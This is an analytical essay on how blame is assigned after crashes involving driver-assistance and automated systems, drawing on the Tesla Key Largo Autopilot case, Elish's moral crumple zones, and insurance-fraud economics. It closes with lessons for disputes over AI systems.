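In Spring, another suburb of Houston, the authorities gave the mistaken account. On 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road, hit a tree and caught fire, killing both men inside. The Associated Press' *In fatal Tesla crash, 'no one' was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported officials' statement that nobody had been in the driver's seat. It noted that it was unclear whether driver assistance had been on, but the obvious suspicion was that the car had been driving itself, and the story spread widely.

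The officers had no apparent reason to protect the driver or harm Tesla. They found a burnt car with an empty driver's seat and drew the wrong conclusion. According to Fortune (2023), the driver had apparently moved to the back after hitting the front airbag.

The fire destroyed the car's data storage device, so investigators relied at first on other evidence. Within a month, the NTSB (2021) reported that the owner's home security camera had filmed him getting into the driver's seat. Its staff also took a similar car to the same road and found that Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, wasn't available there. Shepardson and Jin (2023) reported that a later review of data found nobody had used Autopilot while he owned the car. The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire* attributes the crash to speeding and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two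 sedating antihistamines.

The NTSB published that conclusion in February 2023, 22 months after the crash and 21 months after the video that contradicted the first story became public knowledge.

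## Makers and deployers who blame the human operator

In Spring, the first public account wrongly cleared the man who had been driving. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which early accounts instead put too much blame on the operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish calls an operator a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

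Elish argues that this happens because automation changes who controls a task without changing the rules about who is responsible for it. Computers now do most of the flying on an airliner, but a US regulation unchanged for decades makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it.

Safety certification can also shift blame onto the operator. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. Elish cites research showing that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency. If the pilot can't cope, the software has still met its standard, so officially only the pilot can have failed. The Level 2 label has much the same effect for cars.

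### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and more water drained away. A backup supply couldn't help because someone had left a valve in the wrong position after a routine test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators, surrounded by alarms, concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the core melted.

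The operators made the accident worse, but they had no direct reading of the water level in a crucial tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it too wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor.

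Elish's second case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Without a speed reading, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer turned off the protections that normally stop a pilot from stalling the plane. One of the pilots then pulled the nose up until the plane stalled.

To recover from a stall, a pilot has to push the nose down, but the cockpit's design made that harder to work out. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the nose rose far enough, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the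 tubes froze.

French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the crew's responses, their training and the feedback they got from the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed a certain wrong sequence of commands, the machine delivered radiation while its display indicated that it had not. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the harm came to light slowly, so investigators had found the software error before most people heard about the accidents. The technicians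 also couldn't tell that anything was wrong unless a patient complained of pain.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators become moral crumple zones. They do suggest that operators are most at risk of this when the accident is sudden and famous and the machine did what its designers programmed it to do.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across the road. Uber was both the developer and the deployer, and the operator was a safety driver whose job was to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down just before the impact. Television stations played it repeatedly, and according to Elish, the coverage soon began to focus on the driver. Tempe's police chief told a reporter early on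 that "the Uber would likely not be at fault" and did not rule out charges against the driver.

Two months later, the NTSB stated in its preliminary report that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian as a person. The car was a modified Volvo, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever the system was driving. According to Elish, that braking would otherwise have been expected to stop the car in time.

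In its final report in November 2019, the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. It attributed these failings to the company's weak safety culture.

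Only the safety driver faced prosecution. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### When misplaced blame becomes a strategy

Blame can fall on the operator without anyone intending it. Elish writes that a human can become a moral crumple zone "accidentally or intentionally", and most of her explanation concerns rules, interfaces and news coverage. In her account of Tempe, the police chief and reporters were the first to point to the safety driver, and they had no obvious stake in protecting Uber.

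Blaming the operators at Three Mile Island looks more like strategy. Reporters relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator, all of which had reputations to protect. The management and the regulator were also hiding the extent of the damage from the public. Still, the operators had shut off the pumps, so the officials who spoke of human error may have believed what they said.

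Misplaced blame becomes strategic when a company blames the operator despite knowing that its own system contributed. A company can also prepare its defence before anything goes wrong. Elish describes how Tesla proposed in 2015 that drivers should approve each automated lane change by using the turn signal. That gives the driver a reason to check the mirrors, but it also makes the lane change the driver's decision if something goes wrong. A designer may want the driver to check the mirrors and also welcome the shift in responsibility. It is more suspicious if a company makes a person responsible for stopping the machine without giving that person enough time or information to do it. Google, by contrast, gave up on cars that hand control back in difficult moments because it decided it could not reasonably solve the handover problem.

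Some operators are careless, though, and bad design does not excuse them all. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked the information they needed, but the safety driver in Tempe only had to look up. The pilots of Flight 447 fall in between, since in principle they had enough information and time to recover.

One way to judge such cases is to ask whether a typical conscientious person in the same position would have prevented the harm. If most would have failed, whoever designed the job is mainly at fault. If most would have succeeded, the operator deserves much of the blame, though the company may deserve some too, particularly if it knew its operators often stopped paying attention. A Miami jury had to divide the blame in a case like this in 2025.

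### Key Largo: a dropped phone and a foot on the accelerator

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. Beth Bloom, the federal judge in Florida who heard the later lawsuit, set out its agreed facts in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

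Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and drove at 62 mph. He never pushed the pedal more than 20% of the way down, and Autopilot kept steering. The dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The crash happened 66 seconds later.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it didn't warn him or brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the impact and didn't record a reason. The car ran the stop sign and hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

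At first, McGee blamed himself. He told the emergency operator "I wasn't looking", and told the police that he had dropped his phone and run the stop sign. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds of travel at 62 mph.

But the driver also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle and thought its braking and warning systems had malfunctioned. He may well have been sincere, since a driver who wanted to shift blame strategically is unlikely to have begun by confessing on a recorded emergency line. He could also have known that watching the road was his job and still expected the car to prevent a crash if he failed to.

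### Tesla's case against the driver

The victims' side settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial. In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the crash was "entirely the doing" of a reckless driver. It said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and that no car on sale anywhere in 2019 would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. It also said that the manual and the screen had warned him to stay attentive, and that he had admitted knowing this was his responsibility.

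Business groups supporting Tesla have since made the argument more generally. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers misuse it. The groups warn that manufacturers will stop adding safety features if adding one exposes them to lawsuits for leaving out others. They also point out that extra features can be dangerous. For example, a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may brake for hazards that aren't there and be hit from behind.

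The plaintiffs replied that Tesla should have expected drivers like McGee. They said that the design was defective in three ways:

- Autopilot worked on Card Sound Road, although Tesla's manual said that its steering function was intended only for highways and limited-access roads.
- The car checked a driver's attention through his hands on the wheel, without using a camera to see where he was looking.
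- Its automatic braking responded only to objects in the car's own lane.

The strongest evidence for the second complaint came from the car's records. McGee had collected 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He would often pull over, put the car in park and then drive on with Autopilot running again. On his last trip he already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla had these records but had neither given him more training nor significantly restricted his use of the system. After an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had also advised carmakers to confine such systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers' attention better, but Tesla did not respond.

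The plaintiffs had a weaker case that better design would have prevented this crash. Their experts conceded that his phone might have distracted McGee even without Autopilot, that switching Autopilot off would not have stopped him from accelerating, and that other drivers run the same stop sign without it.

Jurors also heard how Tesla had promoted its software. One advert had told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that by the following year a human who intervened would make driving less safe. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the advert, and he did not believe that Musk's claims had influenced his purchase. Tesla had also commissioned a survey of 675 drivers in Germany, of whom 47 (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

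A company benefits twice if it credits the software when selling the car and blames the driver when someone sues. That is reason to suspect the blame-shifting is strategic, but not proof. Tesla's manual had told drivers to stay attentive all along, and Musk was mostly talking about what future software would do.

Most of what Tesla said about McGee was also true. But it went beyond the agreed facts when it wrote that he had ignored or overridden "every safety feature in his car", because the two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator disabled the automatic emergency braking. Otherwise, they mostly argued about what followed from the facts. The Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* calls this the old product liability question of how far a company must go to make its products foolproof. A company can therefore try to shift all of the blame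 onto a driver while making only claims that are consistent with the crash log.

### The verdict

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025). Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury set compensation for the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million against Tesla alone in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

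The jury held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla, accepting most of the company's account of him but rejecting the claim that the crash was entirely his fault. In experiments by Awad and colleagues, people also blamed the human more than the car when both had made a mistake. Guerra and colleagues propose a rule under which a manufacturer pays only if neither the operator nor the victim was negligent. Under that rule, Tesla would have owed nothing.

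Before the trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million (Fortune, 2025). The refusal proved expensive, but if Tesla expected a loss to cost $243 million, going to trial was the cheaper choice as long as it put the chance of losing below about one in four, ignoring legal fees and the effect on other lawsuits. Tesla had reason to be confident, because blaming the driver had worked before. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* (Thadani and Siddiqui) reports that the company had twice beaten lawsuits alleging design flaws in court and had settled at least four others.

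### The crash data that Tesla said it did not have

After a crash, a Tesla normally compiles a "snapshot" of data from its cameras and software and sends it to the company. Tesla can turn this into a video showing what the car had detected and what it was planning to do. The plaintiffs began asking for this material in May 2023. Tesla said it had found some camera footage and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and that the car had apparently never sent one.

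That was wrong, as Judge Bloom explained in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers, which the Florida Highway Patrol still had. Both sides inspected them that October, and Tesla again failed to produce the snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered the whole snapshot from the Autopilot computer, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla admitted that the data had been on its servers from the beginning.

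A self-described hacker known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart, found the snapshot. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, he opened a copy of the computer's contents in a Starbucks near Miami airport and found the key data within minutes. The car had marked its own copy for deletion, which Teslas do routinely after sending a snapshot. Tesla had suggested switching the computer on to see what it held, but the hacker objected strongly because that could have destroyed the evidence.

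He used the data to make a video for the jury. It showed the car detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet away and a pedestrian from about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through where the couple stood. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds.

Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Its system normally files each snapshot under two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and Tesla said searches for both had found nothing. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy" and called the episode a "ridiculous perfect storm". At the trial, he said the data showed that McGee had time to react, so Tesla would "never think about hiding" them.

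The plaintiffs' lawyers said that Tesla had hidden the data deliberately, and parts of the record do look bad for the company:

- About two months after the crash, a Highway Patrol investigator took the computers to a Tesla service centre, in a visit that one of Tesla's lawyers had arranged. He testified that a technician told him the data were corrupted.
- The technician later said that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence to the contrary.
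- A manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database.

None of these facts shows what anyone at Tesla was thinking. A technician can misremember a routine job years later, and an employee clearing out old files would also be taking "affirmative action." Smith's argument about motive doesn't settle the question either, because the data supported both Tesla's case that an attentive driver could have stopped and the plaintiffs' case that the car had detected people and hadn't warned him.

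In April 2025, Judge Bloom ruled that there was not enough evidence that Tesla had meant to avoid producing the data, though her decision leaves open the possibility that somebody hid it. She called Tesla's conduct a "negligent failure" and ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the material. The plaintiffs had wanted her to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat the defect as proved. She wrote that ruling without a trial would require exceptionally strong proof of serious bad faith.

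Electrek's article mistakenly states that the trial judge in this case sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Judge Bloom had ruled six months earlier and found no such intent. The October sanctions came from a Florida state judge in another fatal-crash lawsuit, according to *Tesla Sanctioned For Withholding Docs In Fatal Crash Case* (Bolado, 2025). That judge penalised Tesla for repeatedly failing to hand over documents about vehicle testing and then producing them in a nearly useless format. Two such disputes make carelessness a somewhat less convincing explanation, but the second is weak evidence of what happened to the Key Largo snapshot.

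Whatever the reason, the missing data helped Tesla for more than five years. The plaintiffs were preparing to go to trial without it, which would have made McGee's confession stand out even more. Tesla's statement was hard to challenge because crash data sometimes really does fail to arrive, as in the earlier model of a silent carmaker. The contrast with Tesla's quick statement after the Katy crash fits a pattern of disclosing good news quickly and bad news slowly, but two crashes seven years apart can't establish that pattern.

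The delay may have cost Tesla far more than the plaintiffs' expenses. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". In its motion, Tesla called the dispute an irrelevant "sideshow" that had turned the jury against the company.

Future plaintiffs may not be able to do the same. The hacker said Tesla has since tightened access to its crash data, and that he could not extract the data from a car that crashed today.

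### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the jury's decision and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed to the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). Several outside groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla that July.

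Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that these damages have no legal basis, partly because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The jury's division of fault alone doesn't establish this, because it only compares Tesla's fault with the driver's. Punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was, and a company with a third of the fault could still have been reckless.

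Tesla has a better argument that the evidence did not meet Florida's standard for punitive damages, which requires clear and convincing proof of a disregard for life comparable to manslaughter. It says a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages on a nearly identical record in Tesla v. Banner, another Autopilot case, in 2025. Judge Bloom had concluded before the trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and make money (Fortune, 2025).

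The outcome will also affect how much a company in Tesla's position gains by blaming the driver. Tesla owes only its own share of the $129 million in compensation, so each percentage point of fault that moves to McGee saves it about $1.3 million. The $200 million in punitive damages doesn't shrink when his share grows. But Tesla and the three states argue that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's own share of the compensation. If so, each point moved to McGee would also lower the cap. The table assumes that total compensation stays the same and that punitive damages are as high as each rule allows.

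| Result on appeal | Tesla owes about | One point of fault moved to the driver saves Tesla about |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $243 million | $1.3 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times Tesla's share | $170 million | $5.2 million |
| Punitive damages capped at Tesla's share | $85 million | $2.6 million |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | $1.3 million |

The third row reflects Tesla's argument that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the amount of compensation it owes. Either cap would reduce Tesla's bill, but it would also make blaming the driver more profitable in future cases, because each point of fault shifted to the driver would reduce the total award by two or four times as much as it would without a cap.

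### Two drivers who overrode the software

The driver in the Katy crash, whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter, also overrode Tesla's software. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that he pressed the accelerator all the way down. McGee pressed it no more than a fifth of the way. In both cases, the records established that the driver was making the car go faster.

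In the Key Largo case, the pedal reading didn't settle who should have prevented the deaths and injuries. The jury also had to consider whether Tesla should have let Autopilot run on that road, and whether it should have kept giving the system to a man whose car had recorded 23 strikeouts. No one can answer either question from a pedal reading. The criminal case in Texas concerns only what the driver did, so these questions may never come up there, but they could in the family's lawsuit against Tesla.

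## What insurance fraud shows about false claims and checking

Nobody has proved that the driver in Katy lied, or that Tesla hid the Key Largo data on purpose, because it is rarely possible to tell from a single crash what anyone was thinking. But insurers handle hundreds of thousands of claims, and economists can search them for patterns that honest mistakes would not produce. An insurer also has much the same problem as a court after a crash under shared control, because the payment depends on what happened, and the claimant was there but the insurer was not.

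### When a check is worth its price

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, set out a model that economists still use for this problem. Costly state verification means paying to find out something that only the other side knows. In the insurance version, one person may suffer a loss, and only that person sees how large it is. The insurer can learn the size only by paying for a check, which is always accurate. The two agree beforehand when to check and how much the insurer will pay in each case.

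If two reports both go unchecked, the contract has to pay the same for each, because otherwise the claimant would always give the one that paid more. Payments can therefore depend on the truth only where someone checks. With fixed rules about when to check, the best contract doesn't cover small losses and pays for larger ones after checking them. Townsend offered this as an explanation for deductibles, the part of a loss that policyholders pay themselves.

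Townsend also showed that random checks can work better than fixed ones. If an insurer checked every claim, nobody would gain by lying, so the insurer could skip a few checks at random and save money without making lying worthwhile.

An insurer always has a reason to skip one more check. According to *The Empirical Measure of Information Problems with Emphasis on Insurance Fraud* (2012), a survey of this research, insurers are tempted to pay small claims without investigating them, and clients who expect that may not tell the truth. In Ontario, Sonnet Insurance used an engineer's evidence to recover $200 from a driver who had submitted an inaccurate accident report, but it failed to recover $1,000 in legal costs, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Disputing a $200 claim* (2025). Pursuing $200 makes sense only if it discourages other people from submitting inaccurate reports.

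### Choosing which claims to check

Insurers decide which claims to investigate by looking for red flags, which are features that are more common in fraudulent claims than in honest ones. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009) showed in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring* that the insurer should investigate every claim whose flags make fraud likely enough and pay the rest. Although this rule is fixed, a claimant who can't control which flags his claim will raise faces something like a lottery over whether it is investigated.

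Dionne and colleagues applied the model to theft and collision claims at a large European car insurer. The insurer's investigators examined 857 suspicious files and classed 673 as established or suspected fraud. By comparing these with files that showed no sign of fraud, the researchers found 13 useful flags. An average claim cost €1,284, an investigation cost €280, and an estimated 8% of claims were fraudulent. The table shows the results of applying the best policy to the insurer's roughly 500,000 claims, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

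| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 40,000 | 460,000 |
| Investigated | about 27,000 (67%) | about 19,000 (4%) |
| Paid without investigation | about 13,000 | about 441,000 |

The insurer would spend about €13 million on investigations and avoid about €34 million in false claims. The net saving of €21 million is 41% of what fraud was costing it. If it investigated the same number of claims at random, it would still spend €13 million but would avoid less than €5 million.

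In the earlier model of a lying driver, everyone was equally likely to be checked. Here a fraudster has a 67% chance of being checked and an honest claimant only 4%. Most honest claimants are never investigated, but they still benefit because only about 3% of unchecked claims are false, compared with 8% of all claims.

These figures come from a calculation, and nobody tested the policy on real claimants. Dionne and colleagues counted suspected fraud as fraud and assumed that an investigation always finds the truth. If some of the 673 files came from honest people with odd stories, the flags partly measure oddness rather than fraud. The policy would also treat some groups more harshly than others. Policyholders without cover for damage to their own cars had an estimated fraud rate of 10%, compared with 5.8% for otherwise similar policyholders who had it, so the policy would investigate 15.8%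 of claims from the first group and 6.4% from the second. Honest people in the first group would be more likely to face delay and suspicion because of other people's fraud.

The €21 million figure also excludes deterrence. With these costs, an investigation pays for itself only if the chance of fraud is above about 22%. Dionne and colleagues show that an insurer can do better by also investigating some claims with a lower chance of fraud, because people who expect a check are less likely to cheat. They conclude that the fraud department should not be a profit centre, since a department judged on its profits would drop those claims.

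Claimants can respond by hiding the flags that insurers use to decide which claims to check. *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud* (Picard, 2025) distinguishes costly state verification from costly state falsification, in which a policyholder spends resources to keep an inflated claim from being detected. When Dionne and colleagues allowed some fraudsters to switch off flags, following the flags that remained informative still made sense, but the checks became less efficient.

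### Faked thefts and inflated repairs

Some policyholders invent or stage a loss, and others exaggerate a real one. Two studies of Canadian car insurance found signs of both by looking at when cheating would be profitable.

Dionne and Gagné (2002), in *Replacement Cost Endorsement and Opportunistic Fraud in Automobile Insurance*, studied a policy option that replaces a stolen or wrecked car with a new one, usually for the first 24 months. Faking a theft pays best just before the option expires, because the car has lost much of its value but the insurer would still replace it with a new one.

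But owners with this option might report more thefts for other reasons. They may have bought it because they live where car theft is common, or become careless about locking up once they had it. Dionne and Gagné separated the explanations by comparing thefts of whole cars with partial thefts, early and late in the period. Owners gain little by faking a partial theft, because the insurer doesn't replace the car.

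| Explanation | Partial theft, early | Partial theft, late | Whole car, early | Whole car, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk owners bought the option | More thefts | More thefts | More thefts | More thefts |
| Owners became careless | More | Even more | More | Even more |
| Owners faked thefts | No change | No change | No change | More |

Whole-car thefts were significantly linked to the option only when it was about to expire, which points to fraud. This inference holds only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of theft. The pattern shows that some owners probably lied, though not which ones, and that is more than investigators can usually establish from one crash.

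Dionne and Gagné (2001), in *Deductible Contracts Against Fraudulent Claims*, studied exaggeration using accident claims filed with 20 Quebec insurers in 1992. Some policyholders had a $250 deductible and others had $500. When there were no witnesses apart from the people in the car, the group with the higher deductible reported losses 24.6% to 31.8% larger, according to the 2012 survey. The average reported loss was about $2,550, so the difference was $628 to $812. People who exaggerated apparently inflated their losses by much more than the extra $250 they had to pay.

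A higher deductible raises the average claim even if everyone is honest, because people stop reporting small losses. Dionne and Gagné corrected for this. People who expect expensive accidents might also choose different deductibles, but that wouldn't explain why the result depended so much on there being no witnesses. Drivers seem to consider who could contradict them when they decide whether to inflate a repair bill.

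### A real loss with a false cause

Blaming the wrong party after a crash differs from both of these because the damage is real and its reported size may be accurate, but the account of its cause is false. The closest insurance evidence comes from Taiwanese car owners.

Pao, Tzeng and Wang (2014), in *Typhoons and Opportunistic Fraud*, studied car owners who had theft insurance, most of whom had no cover for typhoons and floods. If a flood ruined a car without this cover, the owner could collect only by falsely reporting it stolen.

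The data came from a company with more than a fifth of the Taiwanese market and covered ten typhoons between 2004 and 2008. Owners without flood insurance filed 63% of the claims for stolen cars in the month before a typhoon and 80% in the month after. Thieves have no obvious reason to prefer cars without flood insurance, though they might steal more cars after a flood because garages need spare parts.

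Pao and colleagues tested whether the change was specific to the regions each typhoon hit and the month after it. The result was significant at the 1% level for six typhoons, and only at the 10% level for two more. They couldn't test the remaining two, which hit the thinly populated east, for lack of claims there. Claims for stolen parts, which would not have compensated anyone for a flooded car, showed no such pattern.

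The pattern disappeared when the researchers looked at only half a month after each typhoon. Flood claims can take up to a month to arrive, so a shorter period misses many of them, but a result this sensitive to the choice of period deserves some caution. The number of false claims was also small. Across all policyholders, the chance of reporting a stolen car in a given month rose from 0.053% to 0.064%. Most policyholders had no flood damage, so we can infer little from this increase about how many owners with a ruined car were willing to lie.

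The study is still useful because honest error is a poor explanation for these false claims. A driver can sincerely believe he pressed the brake when he pressed the accelerator, but it is much harder for an owner looking at a flooded car to believe it has been stolen.

### What recordings did in individual cases

A driver in San Jose, California, also gave a false account of a real collision. He told his insurer that a truck had hit his Jeep from behind while he was stopped in traffic, and that its driver had refused to pull over. The truck's dashcam showed that he had started a road-rage incident, according to the California Department of Insurance's *‘Road rage doesn’t pay’* (2026). Another motorist had called 911 to report a Jeep swerving between lanes to stay in front of a truck and braking repeatedly. A jury convicted him of insurance fraud, vandalism and reckless driving. On 10 July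 2026 he received 60 days in jail and two years' probation, and was ordered to repay more than $4,000.

Without the video and the 911 call, the Jeep driver's story would have been easy to believe, since people usually assume that the driver behind is at fault. Because the camera belonged to the truck, he could not delete or withhold the footage.

Location data can expose other lies. In Insurance Portal's *Auto theft*, a firm that installs tracking beacons gives the hypothetical example of an owner who says a car was stolen last week, when its beacon last transmitted months ago from the Port of Montreal.

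Examples like these don't show how much dashcams or trackers reduce false claims. Cases reach the news when a recording exposes someone, and a lie that a camera deterred leaves nothing to report. Drivers who choose to buy a camera are probably more careful or more honest than those who don't. To measure the effect, researchers would have to give cameras to some drivers at random and compare how often each group's claims led to disputes and how those disputes ended.

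Staged crashes are harder to expose with a camera because the collision really happens. Four Californians appeared in court on 27 May 2026 over crashes in San Bernardino County, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Four Southern California drivers arraigned in alleged staged crash scheme* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the four, who were friends, deliberately crashed two cars into each other in June 2025 and then sought medical treatment to support their claims. Prosecutors also accuse two of them of causing an earlier crash with a stranger. None of the four has been convicted of these charges. Police body cameras filmed the scene after the June crash, but the investigation began because local police suspected that several crashes were staged. Detectives then established that the people in the two cars knew each other. The estimated loss was $36,000.

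### Uber's allegations of organised fraud

Uber (2025) alleges fraud on a larger scale in a federal complaint filed in Los Angeles. It accuses two law firms, a spine surgeon and a surgery centre, among others, of turning minor collisions into large claims. The lawyers allegedly sent clients with slight or no injuries to chosen doctors, who recommended unnecessary surgery and issued inflated bills. Uber says the doctors had secretly agreed to reduce those bills if the payout was too small. In the cases it describes, the dispute is mostly about the injuries, not whether a crash took place.

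A separate suit in New York goes further and alleges that some collisions were fabricated, according to HotHardware's *Uber Files Racketeering Lawsuit Alleging Elaborate Car Crash Fraud Scheme*. New York's insurance for hired cars pays medical costs and lost wages regardless of who caused the crash. Claimants there can receive those payments without blaming anyone, but they still gain by exaggerating an injury.

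Both suits contain allegations by a company that would save money if courts accepted them. But if the Los Angeles account is accurate, the person making a false claim may not be lying. A patient whose surgeon says the crash damaged his spine will probably believe it, even though the professionals who prepared the claim know it is false.

Uber says it attracts such claims because California requires it to carry $1 million of insurance, far more than most vehicles have. Developers and deployers of AI systems can expect similar claims, since they usually have more money than the people who use their products.

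The total amount of insurance fraud is disputed. HotHardware repeats an industry estimate that fraud costs American consumers at least $308.6 billion a year. Rutgers' *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud* (2024) criticises the estimate and notes that the task force behind it decided not to do its own research into the amount. A company that wants to cast doubt on claims against it can cite the figure, but the figure is not evidence of whether a particular claimant is lying.

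### A driver who allegedly rammed a robotaxi and blamed it

In July 2024, the robotaxi company Waymo sued a Tesla owner from Oakland. It alleged that he drove through a stop sign, accelerated into the back of one of its cars, and hit it again when it tried to pull over. He then allegedly threatened the Waymo representative who came to the scene and posted on X that "this Waymo just rekt me". *Waymo sues alleged vandals who attacked its San Francisco robotaxis* (Dodds, 2024) reports that the company wanted about $46,000 in compensation, $137,000 in damages and the removal of the post. The driver had not responded to the suit when Dodds wrote.

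If Waymo's account is true, the man deliberately shifted blame, since someone who rams a car twice knows that it did not cause the collision. As Dodds describes it, the complaint concerns the damage and the post, not a false claim for money, so this wasn't insurance fraud. Waymo sued over the post even though it had only 352 views, saying that its business depends on attracting new customers and that it was "particularly sensitive to reputational critiques relating to safety".

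A robotaxi should be a tempting target for a staged crash because a wealthy company operates it, but it is also a risky one because the fraudster doesn't control its cameras. KQED's *Man Charged in 17 Waymo Tire Slashings Was Caught by Robotaxis' Cameras* reports that prosecutors said such cameras had caught a person accused of slashing Waymo tyres. The cameras would also record a driver braking hard in front of a robotaxi to get hit. If the robotaxi made a mistake, they would record that too, and the company would then hold evidence against itself.

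### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The insurance studies support the assumptions in the earlier model of a driver at fault that some people give false accounts when they stand to gain enough money, and that they do so more often when nobody can contradict them. Both assumptions should hold for a driver who could blame his car or an office worker who could blame an AI agent.

Penalties carry over less well to disputes between people and AI systems. Leder-Luis and Malani (2025), in *The Economics of Healthcare Fraud*, attribute healthcare fraud partly to expected penalties that are too low, and higher ones might deter someone about to fake a theft. But they wouldn't deter operators who are sincerely mistaken, as some of the Korean drivers may have been, and they could frighten operators out of reporting real machine failures.

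Red flags also depend on experience with past cases. The European insurer could identify 13 of them because its investigators had already decided which of several hundred suspicious files looked fraudulent. Few organisations have a comparable set of disputes about AI systems in which someone has established who was telling the truth. If they built one from cases where investigators only suspected the user, the flags would reproduce those suspicions.

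AI accidents differ most from Townsend's model in who holds the evidence. In the model, the claimant knows the truth and the payer can learn it only by paying for a check. After an accident with an AI system, the deployer or developer, which might have to pay, often has the log and can easily check a user's story. A user who wants to check the company's story may need a lawyer, a court order and an expert, as the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case did.

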